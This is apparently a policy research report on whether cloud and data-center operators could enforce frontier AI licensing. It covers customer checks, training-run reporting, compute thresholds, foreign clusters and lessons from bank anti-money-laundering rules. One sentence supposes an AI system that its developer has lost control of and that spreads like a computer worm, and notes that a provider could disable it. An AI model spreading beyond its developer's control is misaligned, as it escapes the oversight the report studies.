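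In the joint letter, the trade groups also warned that the checks might lead foreign customers to believe American clouds were collecting personal details for the police, and that this could strain the agreement under which companies transfer personal data from the European Union to the United States. BSA wanted providers to keep identity records for at most 90 days, where BIS had proposed two years. A shorter period would reduce the damage from a data breach. But a developer might not release a model until several months after training it, and by then a provider following BSA's suggestion could have deleted the records showing who paid for the compute.

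#### Foreign customers and resellers

Amazon Web Services predicted that the cloud rule would drive customers to foreign cloud companies and to their own, less secure computers (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). BSA thought even a short wait for verification would put American providers at a disadvantage, and asked Commerce to let customers use their accounts while they waited. Such access would be convenient for a start-up trying out a server, but it would be a bad rule for the largest clusters of 2026, because a customer using all of Colossus 2 could reach 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold BSA suggested, in about two days.

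Feldgoise and Dohmen shared the industry's concern that a French or Japanese developer might not want an American company to tell Washington about its models, and could rent computing power elsewhere. They wanted to delay the training reports until allied countries had matching rules. BSA proposed that developers report to their own governments, which would then share the information. In their joint letter, the 11 groups instead suggested limiting the reports to customers from countries of concern. BIS made a similar choice in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

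Resellers caused a separate dispute. The company that owns the servers may never deal with the final customer, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that resellers guard their customer lists because a supplier could use the lists to take the resellers' business. BSA argued that a provider can't see inside a reseller's operations and so can't judge whether the reseller is making a good-faith effort to prevent abuse. It wanted BIS to remove the duty to cut off resellers that don't make that effort. The government answers that a customer who wanted to stay anonymous could otherwise rent from a foreign reseller.

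### SB 1047 and the Diffusion Rule

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier AI.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 affected the cloud companies more directly because it would have limited where they could build. Before the Biden administration published the rule, Oracle executive Ken Glueck argued that it would extend export controls to ordinary commercial cloud computing and hand foreign markets to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia complained that it would control chips already common in gaming computers. Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, supported the rule but asked for changes.

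In the hearing recorded in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Microsoft's Smith supported keeping controls to stop chips from being diverted to China or used remotely by "the wrong users". But he wanted to remove the limits on how many chips most countries could receive, because they signaled to 120 nations that American supply was unreliable. He said a government choosing the basis for its national infrastructure needs to know that the supplier will be able to deliver.

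These differences follow the companies' businesses fairly closely. A limit on chips would cost Nvidia sales no matter who ran the data center. A large American cloud company could probably meet the security conditions, and might gain if its competitors couldn't. But it would struggle to sell long contracts in a country about to reach its chip limit.

Michael Intrator, chief executive of the specialist AI cloud company CoreWeave, told the same hearing that a "patchwork of regulatory overlays" would make it harder to build. He mainly asked for stable rules across all jurisdictions, because AI infrastructure requires such large investments. When a senator asked about policing online content, he said CoreWeave's role was "kind of below that" and that the companies running models would get more of the attention.

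### The hearing of May 2025

At that hearing, on May 8, 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, asked what would happen if the United States adopted a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Smith agreed and said the country had to be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements," including at the state level, because they would slow innovation.

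Lima-Strong describes Altman as rejecting proposals for developers to vet their systems before release. The transcript shows that Cruz had asked about government approval, and that Altman later called outside testing an important part of OpenAI's process. Altman also said that self-regulation wasn't enough and that there should be some rules. Even so, the change from 2023 is plain. That year, Smith told Senator Ossoff that a license should mostly cover deployment, which means requiring approval beforehand. In written testimony in 2025, he asked for faster federal permits for energy projects and more government data for training AI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025).

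Altman gave his own reason when Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked about self-regulation. He said that as he had "learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that policy could go too far. He did not say he had become less worried about AI. He also said that Europe's long regulatory approval process often delayed OpenAI's new products there. And he thought that American models were ahead of China's by "not a huge amount of time", which would make any delay more damaging.

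The obvious alternative explanation is commercial interest. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who guessed that Altman was "doing his best to represent his business and fit in with the vibes". But OpenAI and Microsoft had businesses to protect in 2023 too, when critics such as LeCun suspected that licensing would help the leading companies. Self-interest could explain either position, so it explains the change only if the businesses had changed. To some extent they had, because both companies now had more to lose from delay. OpenAI had more than 500 million weekly users and was building the Abilene site with its partners, and Smith said that Microsoft had 872 permit applications pending in more than 40 countries.

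Politics explains the timing better. In 2023, senators of both parties were designing licenses, and Altman and Smith offered them ideas. In 2025, the committee's chairman opened the hearing by attacking Biden's "busybody bureaucracy", and Schatz said that even on his side nobody was proposing European-style pre-approval. A witness who wanted a licensing agency would have found little support at that hearing. The election doesn't explain everything, since Microsoft objected to the cloud rule and OpenAI to SB 1047 in 2024, while Biden was president. But the companies could make those objections without rejecting federal licensing, and their leaders spoke against prior approval after Trump had returned to office.

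Smith's answer to Cruz was about approving models and didn't mention the data-center license. But in 2023 he had presented that license largely as a way to enforce the model license, so there would be much less reason to have one without the other. He continued to support conditions on data centers abroad. In July 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025) quoted him describing a system in which foreign companies such as G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, could "qualify" to work with American partners and receive technology under safety and security conditions. In the same remarks, he warned against controls so restrictive that Microsoft couldn't offer its services in other countries.

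## How much enforcement power control of data centers gives

When Altman and Smith spoke against prior approval in 2025, they warned about delay but didn't dispute Microsoft's earlier claim that a data-center operator could enforce a license. That claim is most convincing when a developer rents chips in the United States for one very large training run. It is less convincing if the developer owns the chips, needs fewer of them or can find them abroad.

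### Few suppliers and fixed assets

A developer that loses access to its cluster has few alternatives. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Replacement chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) noted in May that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year.

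An operator can stop a customer's computing job by disabling the customer's accounts, so no raid is needed. This could help even if the developer has lost control of its own system. For example, Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could disable an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

The operator also has a lot to lose by breaking the law, because it can't move a site like Abilene abroad.

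An expensive site needs paying customers, which gives the operator a reason not to enforce the rules. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, or about $41 million a day, for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. SB 1047's maximum penalty for an operator's first violation would have been less than two minutes of that rent. Only a threat to the operator's whole business, such as revoking its license, would outweigh such a contract. Cutting off its supply of new chips, as BIS threatened in November 2026, might be another such threat.

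The largest customers also have several suppliers. By May 2026, OpenAI had cloud deals with Google and Amazon as well as its main suppliers, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. If Oracle alone cut it off, OpenAI could move its most important training run to another cloud and postpone other work. A refusal therefore has to bind every operator at once, which requires an official decision they can all look up, such as the developer license in ControlAI's plan.

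### Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli unit

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. The case involved stored data rather than a training run, but it is a rare public example of a large provider investigating and then restricting a powerful customer.

On August 6, The Guardian reported that a military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On August 15, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review led by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms of service prohibited this kind of use.

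The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, according to Smith in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. They didn't open the customer's files. The records supported parts of the article, including details of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions in late September, about seven weeks after the article appeared. A senior executive had notified the ministry late the week before, according to Guardian reporting republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

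The unit had reportedly already moved the data in early August and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian account relayed by GeekWire. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's questions.

The case is good evidence that a provider can cut off even a government customer without a court order or a license. It gives less reason to think that providers can detect misuse themselves. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. Reporters also uncovered Shenzhen University's use of restricted chips through Amazon. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the Shenzhen case to argue that what providers already know about their customers can't replace a duty to verify them and report to the government.

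A frontier training run would be easier to notice than the Israeli unit's recordings. Providers can see how many chips a customer uses without knowing what the customer is doing with them, while Microsoft had to find out what the stored data was. A legal duty to check large customers could also have prompted an investigation before a newspaper did. But a seven-week response would be too slow to stop a training run. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 FLOP per second in the proposed federal reporting rule could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so the run would have ended three weeks before the provider acted.

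### Who runs the frontier clusters

Developers rarely disclose which cluster trained a model, so the best guide to where it was trained is who supplies the developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The table's last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
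|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, account for about 48 percent of the total compute. The other 52 percent belongs to developers that mostly use their own or their parent company's chips. An operator license would therefore put a separate company between the government and the developer for only about half of this compute. The estimates are rough and cover research and serving users as well as training, so the share for frontier training alone could differ.

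Even when the operator is a separate company, it may not be neutral. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so they gain when those developers succeed. Google and SpaceXAI also compete with Anthropic. A competitor might enforce the rules eagerly, or use them as an excuse to delay a rival's training run. The appeals process that Heim and colleagues propose would be especially important in such cases.

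At a site like Meta's Prometheus, the operator is also the developer, so there is no outside customer to identify. A duty to refuse unapproved runs would forbid Meta to train without approval, so the operator license would be a developer license with some added rules about the building.

More AI developers may come to own the compute they use. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in doing so, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion will be the largest site in the world at the start of 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents for Meta's own use. But SpaceXAI has started to rent out chips it once kept for itself, so the trend could reverse.

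### Watching a developer that owns its cluster

Supporters of operator licensing can reply that banks also have reasons to hide their violations, yet governments supervise banks. The tools used to supervise banks could work for data center operators too, although each has a weakness.

Inspectors could visit a data center, count its chips and compare its records with its electricity use. At Meta, they would also have to work out which jobs were frontier training. Outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 Meta divided its AI chips about equally between frontier AI and the software that selects posts and advertisements. That software now relies on large models with the same basic design as language models. Inspectors might not be able to tell the two apart from electricity use alone, so they would need access to job records or staff.

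The company could also separate duties by giving its data-center division a compliance officer who could refuse jobs from the AI laboratory and whom the laboratory's managers could not dismiss. This would help against a research team that ignores company policy, but much less if the chief executive wanted a training run to go ahead.

Direct reporting removes some of managers' discretion over what to disclose, because meters would send chip-hours or power readings straight to the regulator. The equipment would have to resist tampering, as Rahman and Tajdari said of their own detection method. The regulator would also need staff who could interpret data from the largest sites and act on it within hours.

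These measures can make a developer's own cluster visible to the government, but they don't create an independent company that could refuse a training run. The regulator would have to order the developer not to proceed, and the developer would have to obey. If it didn't, the government could revoke the site's license or ask a court to shut the site down. The operator license would still provide a legal basis for inspections and metering.

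### Whether compute still indicates danger

This enforcement power depends on dangerous models needing large training runs, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. The EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI compared more than 200 test results from language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated how much less compute newer models needed to predict text equally well. Text prediction is only an indirect measure of dangerous abilities, and the pace may have changed since 2023.

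At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. It would take about 3 × 10^25 at the slow end of the interval and about 3.6 × 10^24 at the fast end. In all three cases, a threshold of 10^26 would not cover a model trained to that capability in two years.

#### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Developers can also add abilities to a finished model cheaply. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and the training software rewards successful attempts. DeepSeek's researchers tested this in 2025 by training their V3 model on problems with checkable answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, they reported that its score on a difficult high-school mathematics contest rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. The extra training took around 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 percent of what V3 itself had needed. Even at the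 H100's peak speed, that comes to:

101,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on V3 used about a third of the 10^24 FLOP at which Seferis and Fist would have cloud providers flag a job. The experiment shows that a small second stage of training can matter more than its size suggests. But V3 was already a strong model, so the result doesn't mean that someone could train a frontier model from scratch with the same compute. Other developers have since used much more compute for reinforcement learning, and large gains may again require large clusters.

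Distillation is another shortcut, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese developers have been able to stay close to American ones because of large-scale distillation and gaps in export controls. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has an interest in this explanation. If the explanation is right, some of the compute behind a distilled model appears only in the records of the company that trained the better model.

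#### Compute at the time of use

Some gains come after training, because a model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, and a user can run many copies at once. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and about half to serve users. In 2024, research and training had used the larger share.

Chips are also improving faster at running AI agents, which work through long tasks, than their raw speed implies. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It measures growth in how much of this work the chips can do, not in how capable the models are.

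A limit on the size of the cluster a customer rents, like the one in BIS's November 2026 rule, covers this use, but a total-FLOP threshold for training does not.

#### The compute gap between the United States and China

Comparing the United States and China gives a rough test of how closely compute and capability are linked. *America and China*, a November 2026 Freedom Frequency essay by the China analyst Dan Wang, puts American compute at roughly seven times China's and American AI developers' lead at six to nine months.

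The figures are fairly consistent with the growth rates. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If efficiency doubles every eight months, it improves about 2.8-fold a year. Together, these multiply what developers can do by about 9.3 each year, so a country with one-seventh of the compute would catch up with the leader's current position in:

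log 7 ÷ log 9.3 ≈ 0.87 years

That is about ten and a half months, a little longer than the lead Wang reports. The calculation assumes that both countries use equally good algorithms, that China's compute grows at the world rate, and that national totals reflect the size of each country's largest training runs. None of these assumptions is quite true, so the two figures could be close partly by luck. Still, their closeness suggests that compute matters and that a sevenfold advantage may give a lead of less than a year.

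Other estimates of the gap vary. The Next Web (2026) reported that Stanford University found the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, compared with a lead of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan said that Chinese models trailed by "several months or more" and that limited access to compute held their developers back. Both could be right, since a small difference in test scores can take months to close.

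#### Training spread over several sites

Google already runs large clusters on several campuses around Omaha and Columbus, and Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus of the industry. This need not weaken an operator license, because Google controls all of its campuses and a rule for the company as a whole could add up their compute even if no single building reached a threshold.

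Training across unrelated operators is harder to police. Douillard and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, had groups of chips train separate copies of a model and merge their changes only occasionally. With eight groups, the result was as good as ordinary training, although the groups exchanged 500 times less data. The models were small, with at most 400 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on three continents. On the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each piece of text, with a trillion pieces, the run took:

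6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP would be almost 1,700 times as large. The experiment therefore shows that the method works, but not that a developer could use it to hide a frontier run. Such a run would still need a huge number of chips, and each operator would have a large customer to identify.

#### What this means for thresholds

A regulator can't fix these problems with any fixed threshold. The threshold would have to fall as efficiency improves to keep covering the same capabilities, but rise as clusters grow to keep covering the same small group of companies. If it stays at 10^26 FLOP, it will cover more and more companies and still miss increasingly capable models below it.

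Errors in a compute threshold matter less if exceeding it only leads to questions. The developer of a harmless large run then has to do some paperwork, and a regulator can set the threshold low enough to leave a margin for error. If exceeding it means refusal, each error either blocks a harmless project or lets a dangerous one through. The threshold is therefore better suited to deciding which runs an official should examine than to deciding which runs are dangerous.

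### Clusters outside the United States

In 2026, there is still not much AI compute outside the United States for developers who can't train there. Nvidia's William Dally argued at the 2023 Senate hearing that such developers would train elsewhere, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States, about 10 percent to China, and about 18 percent to all other countries combined. The US share may be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) put it at 78 percent of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026.

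Epoch AI's estimates rely on customs records, which work unusually well here because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The records show where the chips went but not who uses them. The estimated shares also depend on the method. The earlier *Trends in AI Supercomputers* looked at individual large systems and put the 2025 shares at about 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China.

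An American operator license could cover every cluster in the United States, including those with foreign customers. The five sites that Epoch AI expects to be the largest once their current expansions finish, in 2027 and 2028, are all in the United States. If a licensed American operator refused a developer, the developer would struggle to find an equally large cluster abroad at short notice. But builders can put a working data center on empty land in under two years, so a strict license could gradually push new sites to other countries.

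The United States has some influence over data centers abroad through its export rules on chips, but it needs the host country's help to enforce them. The current rules also cover only who the customers are, not whether their training runs are safe.

#### Chinese chips and smuggled chips

China is mostly out of reach. It buys more and more of its own chips, which passed half of the domestic market in July 2026, though Nvidia still led in training the largest models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, would make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main constraint is memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of suitable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

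A small share of the world's compute can be enough for a large training run. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or perhaps 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. If they could all run one job at 40 percent efficiency, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about four to five weeks, though Huawei's chips may be less efficient in practice. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats that claim as an open technical question.

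China also has smuggled American chips, which American licenses don't control in practice. Outsiders know little about the smuggling, so Epoch AI's estimate of the total through 2025 ranges widely, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute.

Dally's objection therefore has little force for an American developer looking for a new site next month, but it is strong for a Chinese developer that never needed an American operator. Domestic licensing could prevent dangerous training in most of the world's largest clusters, but it couldn't guarantee that nobody else would train a similar model months later.

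### Which duties survive

The three duties hold up differently against each objection.

| Objection | Identify customers | Report large runs | Refuse unapproved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer owns the cluster | Adds nothing | Survives if inspectors or meters can check the report | Becomes a ban on the developer; only the government can enforce it |
| Dangerous models need less compute | Survives for large customers | Survives, but misses small runs | Survives only if officials judge the model as well as the size of the run |
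| Models improve during use | Survives if the duty covers all large rentals | Survives only if reports include use after training | Does not cover it without a separate limit on use |
| Several operators share one run | Survives, and becomes more important | Survives if a regulator combines the reports | Survives if every operator receives the same order |
| The cluster is abroad | Survives where the operator needs American chips and the host country helps | Same, but needs a new rule | Same, but mainly through chip licenses; fails in China |

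Customer identification fails only where there is no customer, as when a developer owns its cluster. Reporting works in the most cases, but for developers that own their clusters it requires inspectors or meters, which an operator license could provide. Refusing service is the only duty that stops a run. It also requires the most from the government, which must have a way to judge the run before it starts, issue an order that applies to every operator and, for a site like Prometheus, be willing to shut down the developer's own data center.

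## Costs, liability and privacy for infrastructure firms

An operator that must check its customers does work that the government or the developer would otherwise have to do. It pays for the checks, risks a penalty if it misjudges a customer, and reports on companies whose business it wants to keep. US banks have had similar duties since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, so their record is the best available test of this approach.

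### What customer checks cost banks

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial firms spent $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. That is nearly 180 times the $229 million that the 2024 federal budget gave the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports and enforces the rules. The comparison leaves out spending on police and bank examiners, but it suggests how much of the work private companies do.

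The cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules varies widely between banks. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a US Government Accountability Office study of 11 banks and credit unions, estimated their direct costs in 2018 at about $14,000 to $21 million each. On average, 29 percent went to verifying customers' identities and 28 percent to reporting. Most spent between 0.4 and 2.4 percent of their operating expenses on compliance, but one large credit union spent 4.9 percent, according to Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks*.

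Reports can also take much longer to prepare than officials expect. A survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found that suspicious-activity reports took an average of 21.41 hours each, ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. At that average, writing the 4.8 million reports that financial firms filed in the 2025 fiscal year would take about 50,000 full-time employees. The institute has an interest in a high number, and smaller firms' reports may be simpler, but the survey is another reason to doubt the Commerce Department's 20-minute estimate for reporting a foreign training run.

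### What investigators do with the reports

The Bank Policy Institute also found that law enforcement followed up on only about 4 percent of more than 640,000 reports filed in 2017. Government figures seem to contradict this. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) states that IRS criminal investigators searched the database of bank reports in 94 percent of their cases.

Both figures can be right, because investigators mostly search the reports after they have a suspect. Only 11.7 percent of the investigations the tax authority opened that year began with a bank's report.

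The amount of illicit money the system catches is much harder to measure. Teams that review suspicious-activity reports seized $385.4 million over three years, according to the IRS. FinCEN also lists $1.1 billion seized in 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for an award. But its review doesn't estimate what share of all illicit money these sums represent, and seizures don't measure how many criminals the checks deter. After more than 50 years, the evidence from banking still doesn't show whether the checks are worth their cost.

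For compute, this is a stronger argument for keeping good records for later investigations than for raising frequent alarms, though records alone wouldn't stop a dangerous training run.

### Customers that banks drop

Some banks respond to anti-money-laundering rules by dropping customers who look risky. In a GAO survey, an estimated 80 percent of banks near the US-Mexico border (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Branches in the region filed two and a half times as many suspicious-activity reports in 2016 as branches in other high-risk areas.

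An account that needs constant monitoring can cost a bank more than it earns, so the bank may close it without any evidence of a crime. The survey doesn't show how many of these customers were innocent. The equivalent for an operator would be refusing every customer from a certain country, or every start-up with investors it doesn't recognize.

### What carries over to compute

Banks monitor millions of small transactions. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine reports, according to GAO figures cited by Napier AI, a company that sells monitoring software. A cloud or data center operator might have ten customers large enough to train a frontier model, so it could call each one.

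Checks on such customers are also cheap compared with what they spend. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's highest figure for a bank's review of one client was $4,500, less than 0.01 percent of a $50 million training run. The $21 million that one of the banks GAO studied spent in a year equals about half a day of the rent Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI. Direct cost is therefore a weak objection to checking the largest customers, but a stronger one to a rule covering everyone who rents a server, such as the proposed cloud rule, which Commerce estimated might cost up to $171.7 million a year.

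| Feature of bank checks | Fit with large compute customers |
|---|---|
| Verifying identity and ownership | Good. Customers already have the documents, because their banks ask for them |
| Software that looks for suspicious patterns | Poor. There are few customers and no known violations to learn from |
| Sharing suspicions with other firms | Good, if the law protects it. More than 7,200 financial firms have registered to do this |
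| Answering official questions about named suspects | Good. FinCEN sent banks 1,065 such requests in fiscal 2025 |
| Penalties for weak checks | Good, but each penalty could involve a contract worth billions |

Operators would also lack a clear definition of what to look for. Money laundering is a crime that courts have ruled on for decades, but no US law requires a developer to get approval for a training run. Egan and Heim add that AI lacks the kind of established agencies and resources for policing access to compute that banking has for policing money laundering.

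Checking who owns a corporate customer has become harder since Egan and Heim wrote. They hoped a new federal register of company owners would help expose shell companies, but in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and only their foreign owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Banks had hoped to use the register for their own checks, according to *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026). A cloud provider would now depend more on documents from the customer, which a dishonest customer can forge.

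Few banks filed the required reports on large cash transactions until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in filings. Congress also made it a crime to split up deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. A law on compute could likewise make it a crime to split up a training run to stay under a threshold, so that a customer who deceived several operators would also be liable.

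### Why an operator would refuse lawful runs

Penalties can also make operators too cautious. Suppose an operator would earn $10 million on a $100 million contract but can't be sure that the customer's run is lawful. If the run is unlawful, the operator will have to pay twice the value of the contract, which was the maximum penalty in the proposed cloud rule. Let p be the probability that the run is unlawful, and assume that the government always finds out. The operator can expect to lose money when:

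p × $200 million > $10 million

The operator would therefore refuse any customer with more than a 5 percent chance of breaking the law. If 100 customers each had a 6 percent chance, it would refuse all of them, although about 94 would have done nothing wrong. The operator has no reason to consider the losses of those 94 customers, because it doesn't bear them.

A small penalty has the opposite effect. SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first violation at $50,000, so the operator would still earn $9.95 million from a customer it knew was breaking the law. Changing the size of the penalty reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

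The operator would take both errors into account if it also had to compensate lawful customers it refused. If each could recover $50 million, the operator would refuse only when:

p × $200 million > $10 million + (1 − p) × $50 million

This is true when p is above 24 percent. No operator could estimate these probabilities so precisely, but the example shows why a law that punishes only missed violations leads to too many refusals.

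Under BIS's November 2026 export rule, an operator that ignores signs of a Chinese parent company can face severe penalties, but one that turns away a Korean company with a single Chinese investor loses only the sale.

The Remote Access Security Act could make operators more cautious. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of remote access, which includes access on a "negligent" basis. BIS might then be able to punish an operator for carelessness, depending on how it wrote the regulations. The law firm suggests that cloud companies screen users by location and log who uses their systems. It also advises companies to plan for losing access while a license application is pending.

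### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Microsoft's dispute with Nayara Energy in July 2025 is an example of a provider cutting off a customer based on its own reading of the law. Nayara is an Indian oil company in which Russia's Rosneft holds a 49 percent stake. It owns about 8 percent of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. On July 18, the European Union imposed sanctions that covered Nayara, and Microsoft then suspended services to the company. Employees lost access to their email and company data, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

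Nayara sued Microsoft's Indian subsidiary in the Delhi High Court over the suspension of its services, saying that Microsoft had relied on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Nayara complained that it couldn't reach its own data despite having paid for its licenses in full (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). It also argued that neither Indian law nor its contract allowed the suspension (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*).

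The court notified Microsoft of the case on July 28. Two days later, the court learned that Microsoft had restored the services and let Nayara withdraw the suit with the right to return to court. Microsoft said it was discussing "service continuity" for Nayara with the European Union. The judge never ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend service, so the case gives other providers little guidance.

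The dispute was about office software, but a developer could face the same problems. Nayara and Microsoft disagreed about whether Microsoft had to stop serving Nayara in India, even though the EU had publicly named Nayara. An order to refuse compute would therefore have to specify the customer, operators and services it covered.

A developer that lost access to a cluster might also lose access to the data and partly trained model stored there. The government could require operators to return them, but if officials thought the model was dangerous, returning it would defeat the purpose of cutting off access.

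Nayara got its services back within 12 days of the sanctions, which is fast for a legal dispute. A developer renting 20,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each would lose $14.4 million worth of computing in that time.

### Safe harbors, approved runs and appeals

A safe harbor protects a company from penalties if it meets certain conditions. US export law already has one for cloud storage. Since 2016, sending controlled technology to the cloud has not counted as an export if the technology is unclassified, secured with end-to-end encryption that meets federal standards, and not intentionally stored in an arms-embargoed country. A company can check each condition itself.

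Banking regulators are moving toward looser protection. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed that once a bank had properly set up its program, bank regulators could take certain actions against the bank only for the most serious failures in running the program. The Federal Reserve followed in July with a proposal to focus on "significant or systemic" failures. Both proposals are meant to let banks concentrate on risky customers. But under a standard like this, an operator might not know in advance which failures a regulator would consider serious, so the export rule's precise conditions would probably do more to prevent unnecessary refusals.

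A compute operator could be exempt from liability, even if a customer deceived it, provided that it verified the customer's owners, compared the declared use with the chips' activity, and reported any mismatch. The duty to report is essential, because without it a protected operator would have little reason to act on its suspicions. After a report, an official would decide whether to stop the training run.

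A list of approved training runs would leave the operator with even less to judge. Before starting a large job, the operator would check for an approval and refuse the job if there was none. Each approval would have to state the developer, the amount of compute and the dates, or a customer could use approval for one run to carry out another. The list would also show operators what developers are planning, which is a problem when operators such as Google and SpaceXAI compete with their customers. The regulator could instead give each developer a code that lets an operator confirm one approval without seeing the others.

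However, an approved list would make lawful developers wait. If the developer in the last example had already reserved its chips, a 30-day review would cost it $36 million. The government would need a deadline for its decisions and a rule for what happens if it misses it.

Refused customers also need to know the reason so that they can appeal. US banks cannot legally reveal that they have filed a suspicious-activity report. In September 2026, regulators clarified that banks may still tell customers that a restriction relates to suspected fraud, and may ask them about a transaction. An operator could similarly tell developers that the activity on their chips didn't match their declaration, without revealing whether it had told the government.

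If an official orders a provider to refuse service to a developer, the developer should be able to appeal against the government instead of having to sue the provider. Nayara, for example, sued Microsoft in Delhi over European Union sanctions.

### What US law lets a provider hand over

BSA cited the Stored Communications Act against the proposed cloud rule. The act mainly restricts what a provider may disclose, so providers can still collect identity documents and keep billing records. SIIA (2024), another software trade group, agreed with BSA that the reports the rule would require conflicted with the act, and wrote that none of the act's exceptions applied.

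One exception is the customer's consent, which an operator could request in its contracts. A customer might object that its consent wasn't voluntary if the government made the operator ask for it. The act also allows disclosure in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but that wouldn't cover routine reports. Congress could settle the matter by adding an exception for large training runs, which the Commerce Department can't do by regulation.

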